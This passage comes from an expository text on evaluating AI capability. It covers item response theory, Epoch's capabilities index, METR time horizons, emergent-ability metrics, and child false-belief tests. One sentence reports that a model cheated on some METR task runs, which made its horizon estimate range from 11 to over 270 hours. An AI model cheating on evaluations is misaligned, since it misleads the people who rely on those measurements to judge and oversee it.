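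Twelve models are very few for this analysis, which estimates four parameters for every item. The fourth, feasibility, is the highest success rate a perfect model could reach, and Zhou and colleagues interpret low values as a sign of badly written questions. If all 12 models fail an item, it could have high difficulty or low feasibility, and we can't tell which from their answers. Some items that appear flawed may just be hard, in which case the benchmarks have a higher ceiling than the estimated difficulties suggest.

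### The models behind the item parameters

Designers of human tests can calibrate items on thousands of people drawn from the population they want to test. AI researchers use whichever models they can run or find results for, typically tens or hundreds, and there is no agreed population of language models to sample from at random. Adding many weak models to the reference group changes what an ability of θ = 0 means. The choice of group also affects the ability reported for a model that gets every answer wrong, because that estimate depends on a prior centred on the group's average.

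Many of the models are related, because developers often produce several versions from one base model. Takayama and Shimizu note that this can violate the independence their standard errors assume. In an extreme case, a table of 100 models might contain ten near-copies of each of ten models. It would then hold little more information about the items than a table of ten models, and the true standard errors of the item parameters would be about three times the reported ones. Asking one model the same questions repeatedly doesn't solve this, because it adds no new test-takers. Adding questions doesn't solve it either. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that more questions improve the estimates of the models' abilities but do little for the item parameters.

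Item parameters can also depend on which models are tested. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran three sets of six models 20 times on each item and flagged items on which success did not rise with the models' overall performance. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they flagged 3.8% of items with Qwen2.5 models but 28.1% with a mixed set. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, 62% of items showed no upward trend across the Qwen3 family. Such an item has no measurable discrimination for those models, though it might have some for others.

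Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested the fitting methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical methods sometimes became impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. The standard error of 0.13 in the earlier example is a best case because it treats the item parameters as known.

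### More than one ability

All the calculations so far assume that a single ability explains the answers. For the eight safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' benchmark-level abilities and three explained 77%. Models that scored high on refusing harmful requests tended to score low on answering harmless ones, so a single number for "safety" would hide a trade-off. But Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they allowed several abilities than when they fitted one to each benchmark. With about 100 models, the extra parameters may reduce precision more than they improve realism.

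A floor effect can also make questions that require the same ability appear to require different ones. Takayama and Shimizu found that the main pattern of correlation accounted for 64% of the variation between items in high school psychology but only 26% in abstract algebra, one of the harder subjects. Abstract algebra may involve several separate abilities, but if most of the models were close to guessing, their answers would show little correlation even if every question required the same ability.

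Even when one factor fits well, it may not be the ability the test is named after. If a few of the reference models can't produce the format that the 50 invented programming tasks require, they fail every item, and the fitted θ partly measures formatting.

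## Putting models on one ability scale

A score of zero on a very hard test reveals little about a model, but most models have also taken easier tests. If some stronger models have taken both an easier test and the hard one, their results show how much the two tests differ in difficulty. An evaluator can then put all the models on one scale, even those that never took the same test.

### Joining tests through the models they share

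Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI progress from the research institute Epoch AI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope, and σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This is the two-parameter model of item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of each item. The researchers used average scores because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions.

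Suppose three models take an easy benchmark with 100 questions and a hard one with 50. To keep the arithmetic simple, both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Score on the easy benchmark | Capability C | Score on the hard benchmark | Success rate on the hard benchmark according to the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | −2.2 | 0% | 0.15% |
| Middle | 50% | 0 | 0% | 1.3% |
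| Strong | 95% | 2.9 | 20% | 20% |

Each model's capability is ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is its score on the easy benchmark. Strong scored 20% on the hard benchmark, which puts that benchmark's difficulty at 4.3, or 1.4 units above Strong's capability. With that difficulty, the curve gives different success rates for Middle and Weak, even though both scored zero. At those rates, Middle would get all 50 questions wrong 52% of the time and Weak 93% of the time, so their zeros are unsurprising. The same method works at the top of the scale, where a hard benchmark can separate two models that both score 100% on an easy one.

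Filling in 1.3% for Middle assumes that both benchmarks measure the same ability. If the easy one tests arithmetic and the hard one tests mathematical proof, Middle may be fairly good at arithmetic but unable to prove anything, which would explain its zero on the hard benchmark just as well.

The 1.3% figure also depends on the shape of the curve. Only Strong has a score above zero on the hard benchmark, and one score can't determine both a difficulty and a slope. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, Middle's rate would be 0.07%. If scores rose with capability in a straight line and stopped at 0% and 100%, Middle's rate would be exactly 0. Ho and colleagues found that such a line fitted their real data about as well as the S-shaped curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). The easy benchmark therefore gives good evidence that Middle is more capable than Weak, but not that Middle can solve any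 of the hard questions.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index in practice

The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so fewer than one in five model-benchmark pairs had a score. A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks.

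Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and gives a range of plausible values for every other model. Two of its benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model would have to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off behind such differences. With a fixed number of questions, a designer can give them all a similar difficulty and measure precisely near that level, or vary their difficulty and measure a wider range less precisely.

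Epoch replaces every score of 0 with 0.1%, because the probability distribution it fits can't produce an exact zero. A zero on 50 questions therefore becomes the same number as a zero on 5,000, although 50 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8%. The method estimates how noisy each benchmark is, which may make up for some of this. Epoch also leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. A model that scores close to zero on everything therefore gets no index value, which is more cautious than giving it a value that depends mostly on the assumptions.

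A benchmark's difficulty is also hard to estimate when nearly all models score near the floor. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them. Nearly all the scores lay on the lower flat part of the curve, where a large change in difficulty barely changes the fit.

### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

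METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a similar curve but measures difficulty directly. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times as the length of the task. The chance that a model succeeds is then

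P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Because people set the difficulty, even a task that every model fails has a finite place on the scale.

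On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures determine the slope, β. Going from 50% to 80% raises the log-odds of success by ln 4, or 1.39. The 50% horizon is 3.42 doublings above the 80% horizon, so β = 1.39/3.42 = 0.41. A 24-hour task is 2.32 doublings above the 50% horizon, which makes the log-odds −0.94 and the predicted success rate 28%.

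A model with a horizon of under five hours could therefore complete more than a quarter of day-long tasks. The same formula gives a success rate of 10% on tasks that take about 200 hours and 1% on tasks that take about 12,500 hours, or six years of full-time work. METR has no tasks that could test those last two predictions, which rest only on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape.

A success rate of 50% near the horizon also hides differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR can tell these groups apart because it runs each task six times.

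### At the limit of METR's tasks

In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Even if a model failed all five, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate would be 45%.

METR had already tried to extend the range. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a new task set with 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called this set "nearly saturated" and said that continuing with the method would require even longer tasks.

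With so few long tasks, the scoring of individual runs can affect the estimate more than the model's ability does. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* checked METR's data on October 6, 2026, and found that the last logged update to the results page was on May 8.

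The fitting method also affects the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme, lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

Failures on short tasks can raise a model's horizon. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, reports that changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes would lower its 50% horizon by about 25%. Because METR's formula has no lapse rate to account for these failures, they flatten the fitted curve, as a single lapse did in Wichmann and Hill's example, and the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The essay's related explanation is that METR's short and long tasks come from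 different collections and need different slopes.

### More than one ability

Both scales give each model one number, which works to the extent that models good at one kind of task are also good at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It accounted for about half the variation, and its largest weights were all positive, so it looks like general capability. Filling in missing scores from similar models may have exaggerated this component, since doing so makes the scores more alike.

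The second component was only borderline significant compared with random data. Models scored high on it if they did well on computer-use tasks and badly on vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

This pattern causes errors when researchers use a single number to fill in missing scores. Ho and colleagues found that their predictions for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the index. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports different values from Epoch's partly because it uses a larger set of benchmarks and leaves out eight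 that people find easy.

Epoch gives two possible explanations for the general component. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may work separately on many abilities and improve them all at the same time. Scores on existing benchmarks would look much the same either way. But a high index value is good evidence that a model can do an unfamiliar task if there is one underlying ability, and little evidence if there are many and no developer has worked on that task. Epoch considers Claudiness weak evidence for the second explanation.

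The general component may also mostly reflect model size, as Ryan Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (February 2026). Statistical methods from psychology infer hidden abilities from scores without accounting for model size, so the main "ability" they find is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Methods based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size, don't account for measurement error, so the quirks of particular benchmarks can be mistaken for abilities. Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. Size influences several abilities, and these abilities influence the scores, which also contain measurement error.

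Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from a public leaderboard of open models. The structured version no longer had the dominant size-like factor, and it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than the scaling-law method. Predicting left-out scores is a better test than matching known ones, because a method fitted to the quirks of some benchmarks should do worse on others. One reason for caution is that most models on the leaderboard are adaptations of a few base models, as Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. Size is also only indirect evidence of ability. If two models have the same poor scores, a method that uses size can give the larger model a higher estimate even if that model's training failed.

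Krumdick and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind, with 65 models and 163 tasks. They estimated a general ability and several narrower ones for each model. They could then predict a model's scores on 112 tasks from its answers to 16 questions from other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Using a single ability gave less accurate predictions. But other models had already taken those 112 tasks, so the researchers knew how hard the questions were. Predicting results on a task that no model has tried would be harder.

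### Rating tasks by what they demand

All these methods learn what the abilities are from differences between models, so they can't find an ability that every model lacks. The ADeLe Team makes this point when arguing for its own approach, published in *Nature* in 2026. That approach defines 18 abilities in advance, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of various sciences. A written guide describes levels of demand for each ability, and every test question gets a level for all 18.

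The researchers then plot a model's success rate against the level of demand. Success falls as demand rises, and the level at which it drops off indicates the model's ability. If a model fails many questions that require advanced chemistry knowledge but little reasoning, and passes others that need more reasoning and no chemistry, it probably lacks the chemistry knowledge. A single "science" score could not show whether the model lacked knowledge or reasoning ability.

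The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to test with those the questions required, and gave nine of the benchmarks a validity score of 0%. Many of them required knowledge that their designers hadn't mentioned.

To test the approach, the researchers predicted which questions 15 models would answer correctly, using models up to OpenAI's o1 from 2024. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, both from tasks left out of the fit, the first had the higher predicted chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. The results show that the ratings carry over to new tasks, but not how accurate the predicted success rates are. They are also least informative where a model's limits are highest, because some levels of demand had very few questions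 and at least one had only one.

The ratings depend on the guide, so they don't change when new models appear, whereas adding results to Epoch's index can shift the values of models already in it. If the guide omits an ability that a task needs, a model's profile can't explain its failures on that task, and a plot for one ability may fall because questions that demand more of it are also harder in other ways.

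### Zero, units and predictions beyond the tasks

Like other scales from item response theory, Epoch's has no natural zero or unit. GPT-5's capability was 2.65 on the original paper's scale and is 150 on the current one. Ratios between index values are therefore meaningless, and a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

The distances between models on the scale are more controversial than their order. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this follows from the choice of curve. The logistic curve treats an increase from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as one unit of capability (if the slope is 1), but another curve could fit the scores equally well and give different distances. The essay accepts that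 the order is mostly sound and says that the choice of curve has little effect on the overall picture. Its main objection is to Epoch's assumption that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, without which the data would establish only the order.

METR's scale has a real zero and a familiar unit, but hours of human work aren't necessarily units of ability. In the essay, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is only 1.3 doublings. When Epoch launched its index, one doubling of the horizon corresponded to about five points, so steady progress on the index would appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

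The choice of scale matters for claims about how fast AI is improving, but less for whether a model can do a certain task. Predicted success rates depend on the shape of the success curve and the choice of tasks, but not on the scale's unit or zero point. METR expects time horizons in different areas of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are also tidier than most real jobs, and it found that models do worse on messier tasks.

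Even the length of a task depends on who does it. According to the essay, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors on some tasks from METR's codebase. A task that takes a contractor 24 hours might take someone who knows the code less than three.

An evaluator can check a prediction about tasks outside a test's range by building a few such tasks. If Claude Opus 4.5 completes 28% of 24-hour tasks, as predicted, it would fail ten new ones in a row only about 4% of the time, so ten failures would be good evidence against the prediction. But timing just one expert on each of the ten tasks would take about 240 hours of work.

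## Sudden jumps in ability and the choice of metric

Anyone who predicts a strong model's success rate from the results of weaker models assumes that ability grows steadily. In 2022, researchers collected dozens of cases in which it seemed to jump. Scores stayed at zero or chance level while training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) grew a hundredfold or more, and then the scores rose steeply. Either the smaller models lacked the ability, or they had some of it and the tests could not detect it.

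### The claim of emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict such an ability. Although this definition refers to abilities, their evidence was scores that stayed near chance up to some model size and then rose well above it.

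Arithmetic was a prominent example of a sudden jump in ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

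Word in Context, a test of word meaning, provides another example of how easily people can misinterpret a chance-level score. GPT-3, released in 2020, did no better than guessing on it with one solved example in the prompt. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design but had 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance. The model size at which an ability appears can also vary. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

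"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" considers whether the scoring could be responsible for the sudden jumps. On six of the tasks, cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives the right answer a higher probability, improved among small models even while their scores stayed flat. But the paper treats scoring as at best part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the answer isn't a long string that has to match exactly.

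### How exact matching hides steady progress

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric could explain many of the jumps. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the scorer accepts it only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability q, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability

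q^L.

The table applies this to answers of ten tokens.

| Chance that each token is right (q) | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of scoring 0 on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 | 91% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 | Practically none |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 | Practically none |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 | Practically none |

Raising per-token accuracy, q, from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three errors per answer and adds 11 percentage points to the score. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 removes half as many errors but adds 49 points. On a test of 100 questions, a model with q = 0.5 would probably score 0, even though it gets half the tokens right.

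To connect q with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N. The success rate for the whole answer is then

exp(−L(c/N)^a),

where c and a are positive constants. This is the kind of curve that the developers of PassUntil fitted to success rates too low for ordinary tests. In this formula, a longer answer moves the curve towards larger models but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic scale of size. If a is 0.5, a model needs 100 times as many parameters to reach a given success rate on ten-token answers as on one-token answers.

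The rise can still look like a sudden jump if few models are available. The GPT-3 family had only four publicly available sizes at the time, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, was 26 times the size of the next. With a = 0.5, a success rate of 1% at 6.7 billion parameters would become 41% at 175 billion, and the gradual climb would be hidden because there were no models of intermediate size.

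### Changing the metric and enlarging the test

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. They kept the GPT-3 models' answers and changed only the scoring. Under exact matching, accuracy on long answers jumped at the largest model size. They then used token edit distance, which counts how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved gradually.

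They also generated more test questions to measure lower success rates under exact matching. On the larger tests, every model, including the smallest, scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as q^L predicts.

For other model families, they relied on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under exact matching or multiple-choice grading. That figure would be more informative with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. A multiple-choice answer can be a single token, so q^L doesn't explain a jump there. But a model scores only if it gives the right option the highest probability, so a small improvement can raise the score sharply if many questions are close to that threshold.

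Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained simple networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks appeared to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that a metric can produce a jump without any sudden change in the network, but it doesn't establish which jumps in language models arose that way. The researchers say they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

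### What partial credit leaves open

Berti and colleagues object that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that the results from the larger test sets appear on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look undramatic. The logarithmic axis helps show whether small models ever succeed, but the rise is still enormous for someone deciding whether to rely on a model's arithmetic.

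A more basic problem is that the digits of an answer are not equally hard. Imagine a model that multiplies two-digit numbers whose products have four digits. It has learned to work out the last digit from the last digits of the two numbers and to estimate the first digit from their rough size, but it guesses the two middle digits. On average, 55% of its digits are right, so q^L predicts that 9% of its answers will be fully correct. The actual rate is 1%, because both guesses have to be right. Its partial-credit score would improve steadily as it learned the first and last digits, even though it would have no method for the middle ones.

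Even its 1% success rate is 100 times the rate for guessing all four digits, so a score above chance doesn't show that a model can do the whole calculation. It is fairer to compare the model with a guesser who already knows the easy digits. A smoother metric can show that a model is improving at something, but an evaluator still has to find out whether that includes every part of the task.

Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, scored the steps of a solution instead of its tokens. They wrote programs that generated 100 questions about Korean dates and zodiac signs, along with step-by-step solutions. For example, a model might be told that someone's birthday was two days before a named holiday and have to give the lunar calendar date three days after the birthday. Models trained with fewer than 2 × 10^25 operations scored close to zero, and scores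 rose sharply above that level. The best of the 20 models, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, averaged 45%.

The researchers then fitted straight lines to the weaker models' accuracy at each step and used them to predict the accuracy of the five strongest models. The predictions worked for every intermediate step but failed for the last one. In the zodiac questions, the last step is a simple division, so Son and colleagues doubt that it requires a new ability. They suggest that errors accumulate over the steps. With seven steps, a model that gets each one right 60% of the time would get 3% of the questions right, and a model that gets each one right 90% of the time would get 48% right.

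Accumulated errors alone don't explain why only the last prediction failed. The same two models would still be right after six steps on 5% and 53% of the questions, almost the same pattern as after seven, so a straight line that works for the sixth step should nearly work for the seventh. The steps may not be equally hard or independent, and 50 questions of each type is a small test, so the experiment is better evidence that the mismatch exists than of what caused it. It also shows that partial credit is of limited use for forecasting, since accurate predictions for the steps did not give an accurate prediction for the answer.

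### A threshold in training loss

If the metric caused the jumps, they should disappear when researchers use a continuous one. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by pre-training loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gives to the token that comes next. Models with the same loss had about the same scores on 12 sets of questions, whatever their size or amount of training text.

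On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions or mathematics word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then started to climb. A loss of 2.2 means the model gives the actual next token a geometric mean probability of about 11%.

For the two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the average probability that the models gave to the correct option. This measure has no cutoff and doesn't require a long answer to be entirely correct, but it too stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2. Neither exact matching nor the multiple-choice cutoff can explain that result.

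The Brier score, another continuous metric, did improve earlier. It adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. A model that puts all its probability on one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. So a model can halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. This also weakens Schaeffer's finding that jumps by Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score.

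Du's results show a delayed start more than a sudden leap, because scores climbed gradually once the loss had passed 2.2. The threshold depends on the training text and how the software divides it into tokens, so other developers can't use 2.2 as a warning level. Since the researchers tried continuous metrics only on the exam questions, exact matching could still explain the flat scores on the word problems.

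A 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, described by Berti and colleagues, also found sudden changes. The researchers mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. Models memorised almost nothing from the biographies until these made up a critical share of the text, even if each fact had appeared thousands of times. A similar transition occurred with model size, and both transitions were visible in the loss on the biographies. Because loss is a continuous measure, these jumps are good evidence that the models themselves changed.

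### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, divided the 14,042 questions of MMLU into ten groups by difficulty and tested 56 models. They used a version of the Brier score that depends only on the probability a model gives to the correct option. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. These opposite trends roughly cancelled out among the smaller models, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began to rise again.

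One of the hardest questions asks which way heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't", and 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse on this question than one that has learned nothing, so in such cases a score at or below chance hides real learning.

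Wu and Lo defined difficulty by how well the models below the jump did on each question, which may have produced part of the pattern. Suppose the smallest models give every option a 25% probability and slightly larger ones develop a habit, such as favouring option A. Questions whose answer is A would count as easy and the others as hard. Performance would then rise on the easy questions and fall on the hard ones, although the models had learned nothing about either. One of the easiest questions asked how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, with answers running from 90% (option A) to 30% (option D). The small models' probabilities fell steadily from A to D. They may have known the answer or simply preferred the first option or the largest number. Measuring difficulty with a separate set of models would not fully solve this if those models had the same habit, but shuffling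 the options would reveal a preference for A.

To forecast the jump, the researchers fitted one curve to the trend on easy questions and another to the opposite trend on hard ones, using only models below the jump, and averaged the two. On three sets of questions, this predicted the later rise better than an S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy. But they had located the jump by hand and chosen the types of curve after seeing the trends, which a developer who doesn't know whether a jump is coming couldn't do.

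### Training runs that differ only by chance

Most comparisons of model sizes use one training run per size, because training is expensive. Each run depends on a random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values, among other things. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with hundreds of seeds at each size. For one task, they trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

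At many network sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers fairly well and one that could not. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, although the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Exact matching did not cause the clusters, because they remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

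Suppose that training succeeds 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the time at four increasing model sizes. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 23% chance of seeing three failures followed by a success. A second laboratory using the same methods has a 15% chance of seeing one failure followed by three successes. Both would report a sudden jump, but at different sizes. So even if one model's failure is real, it may be weak evidence of what other models of its size can learn.

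Depth mattered as well as chance in these experiments. Networks with one or two layers always failed at the longer additions, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so someone who did a single run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

To study larger models, the researchers took Qwen2.5 models, reset their final layers at random and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text came from MMLU, the runs of the 500-million-parameter model again fell into two clusters, which were also visible in the loss. One cluster scored around 25% or higher and the other close to 0%. The low cluster did worse than guessing, which would score about 25%, because its models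 failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. The split was therefore in whether models learned the format, not in how much they knew.

Random variation may also explain why large surveys of models find no jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of two public leaderboards, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition as model size increased. An average over many models can rise smoothly even if each model either has an ability or lacks it, because the share of models with the ability grows gradually.

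### Looking inside a model as it learns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities appear during training. The researchers studied the Pythia models, a public series with saved copies from many stages of training, using ten runs at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. In one task, the model sees a sequence of numbers that starts to repeat and has to predict the next number. The answer is a single token, so errors can't accumulate, and the researchers measured its probability directly.

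In the plotted training run, the probability stayed very small and then jumped between two consecutive saved copies of the model, which were at most 1,000 of the run's 143,000 training steps apart. The jump came at different times in different runs. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, but all the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did.

The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, some attended to the previous token and others to the token the model had to copy. The researchers took the last version of the model saved before the jump and forced up to 16 of its heads to use the attention patterns from after it. This recovered most of the improvement without further training.

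The earlier copy could evidently use the right patterns to find the answer but couldn't produce them itself. The researchers had to supply them from a later copy, so the result is not evidence that the earlier copy had the whole ability. It had many of the parts but lacked an essential one. In the modular addition network described earlier, by contrast, a general method was already present while memorised answers held down the score. The two networks could look the same to someone who saw only their low scores.

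Sudden learning of this kind can happen while the overall loss falls smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small network to predict 16 bits, each of which depended on three bits of the input. Its loss fell in steps, and each step came from learning the rule for one more bit. A language model learns a vast number of patterns at different times, so its average loss could fall smoothly even if it learned each one abruptly.

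The Pythia models are tiny by current standards, and copying a sequence is much simpler than writing a program. For more complex abilities, a change inside the model may not coincide with a change in its scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, notes that the two changes can happen at different times and that one can be more abrupt than the other.

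## Task demands and knowledge that does not reach the answer

A model's internal states can carry information that its answers do not reflect. Psychologists face a similar problem with young children, who sometimes answer a question wrongly even though their behaviour suggests they know the right answer.

### False-belief tests

In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy who puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. When asked where the boy would look for his chocolate, three-year-olds usually pointed to the new cupboard, while most children over six pointed to the old one. This became the standard false-belief test, which measures whether a child understands that other people can be wrong about the world.

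A child who fails may lack that understanding, but the question also requires the child to follow a story, remember two places and resist pointing to the chocolate. These are task demands, difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. Wendy Clements and Perner (1994) reduced them by recording where children looked while waiting for a character to return. From about age three, many children looked towards the place where the character would wrongly search, even though they then gave the wrong spoken answer. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor's search did not match her false belief, as if it surprised them.

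Psychologists disagree about whether looking and speaking show the same ability. If they do, the child already has an understanding that the spoken question fails to detect. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed instead that people have two systems for tracking what others think. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) summarises their account as one fast, automatic system and one slow, effortful system. A child could then have the fast system without the slow one. Sceptics add that a child might only have learned the rule that people search where they last saw a thing, which requires no idea of belief.

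The looking results are also less secure than they once seemed. In 2018, Louisa Kulke and colleagues repeated four influential tests of anticipatory looking with the original materials. Only one reliably gave the original result, and it no longer did after they removed flaws in its design. Scores on the four tests also did not correlate with each other, though they should have if all four measured one ability.

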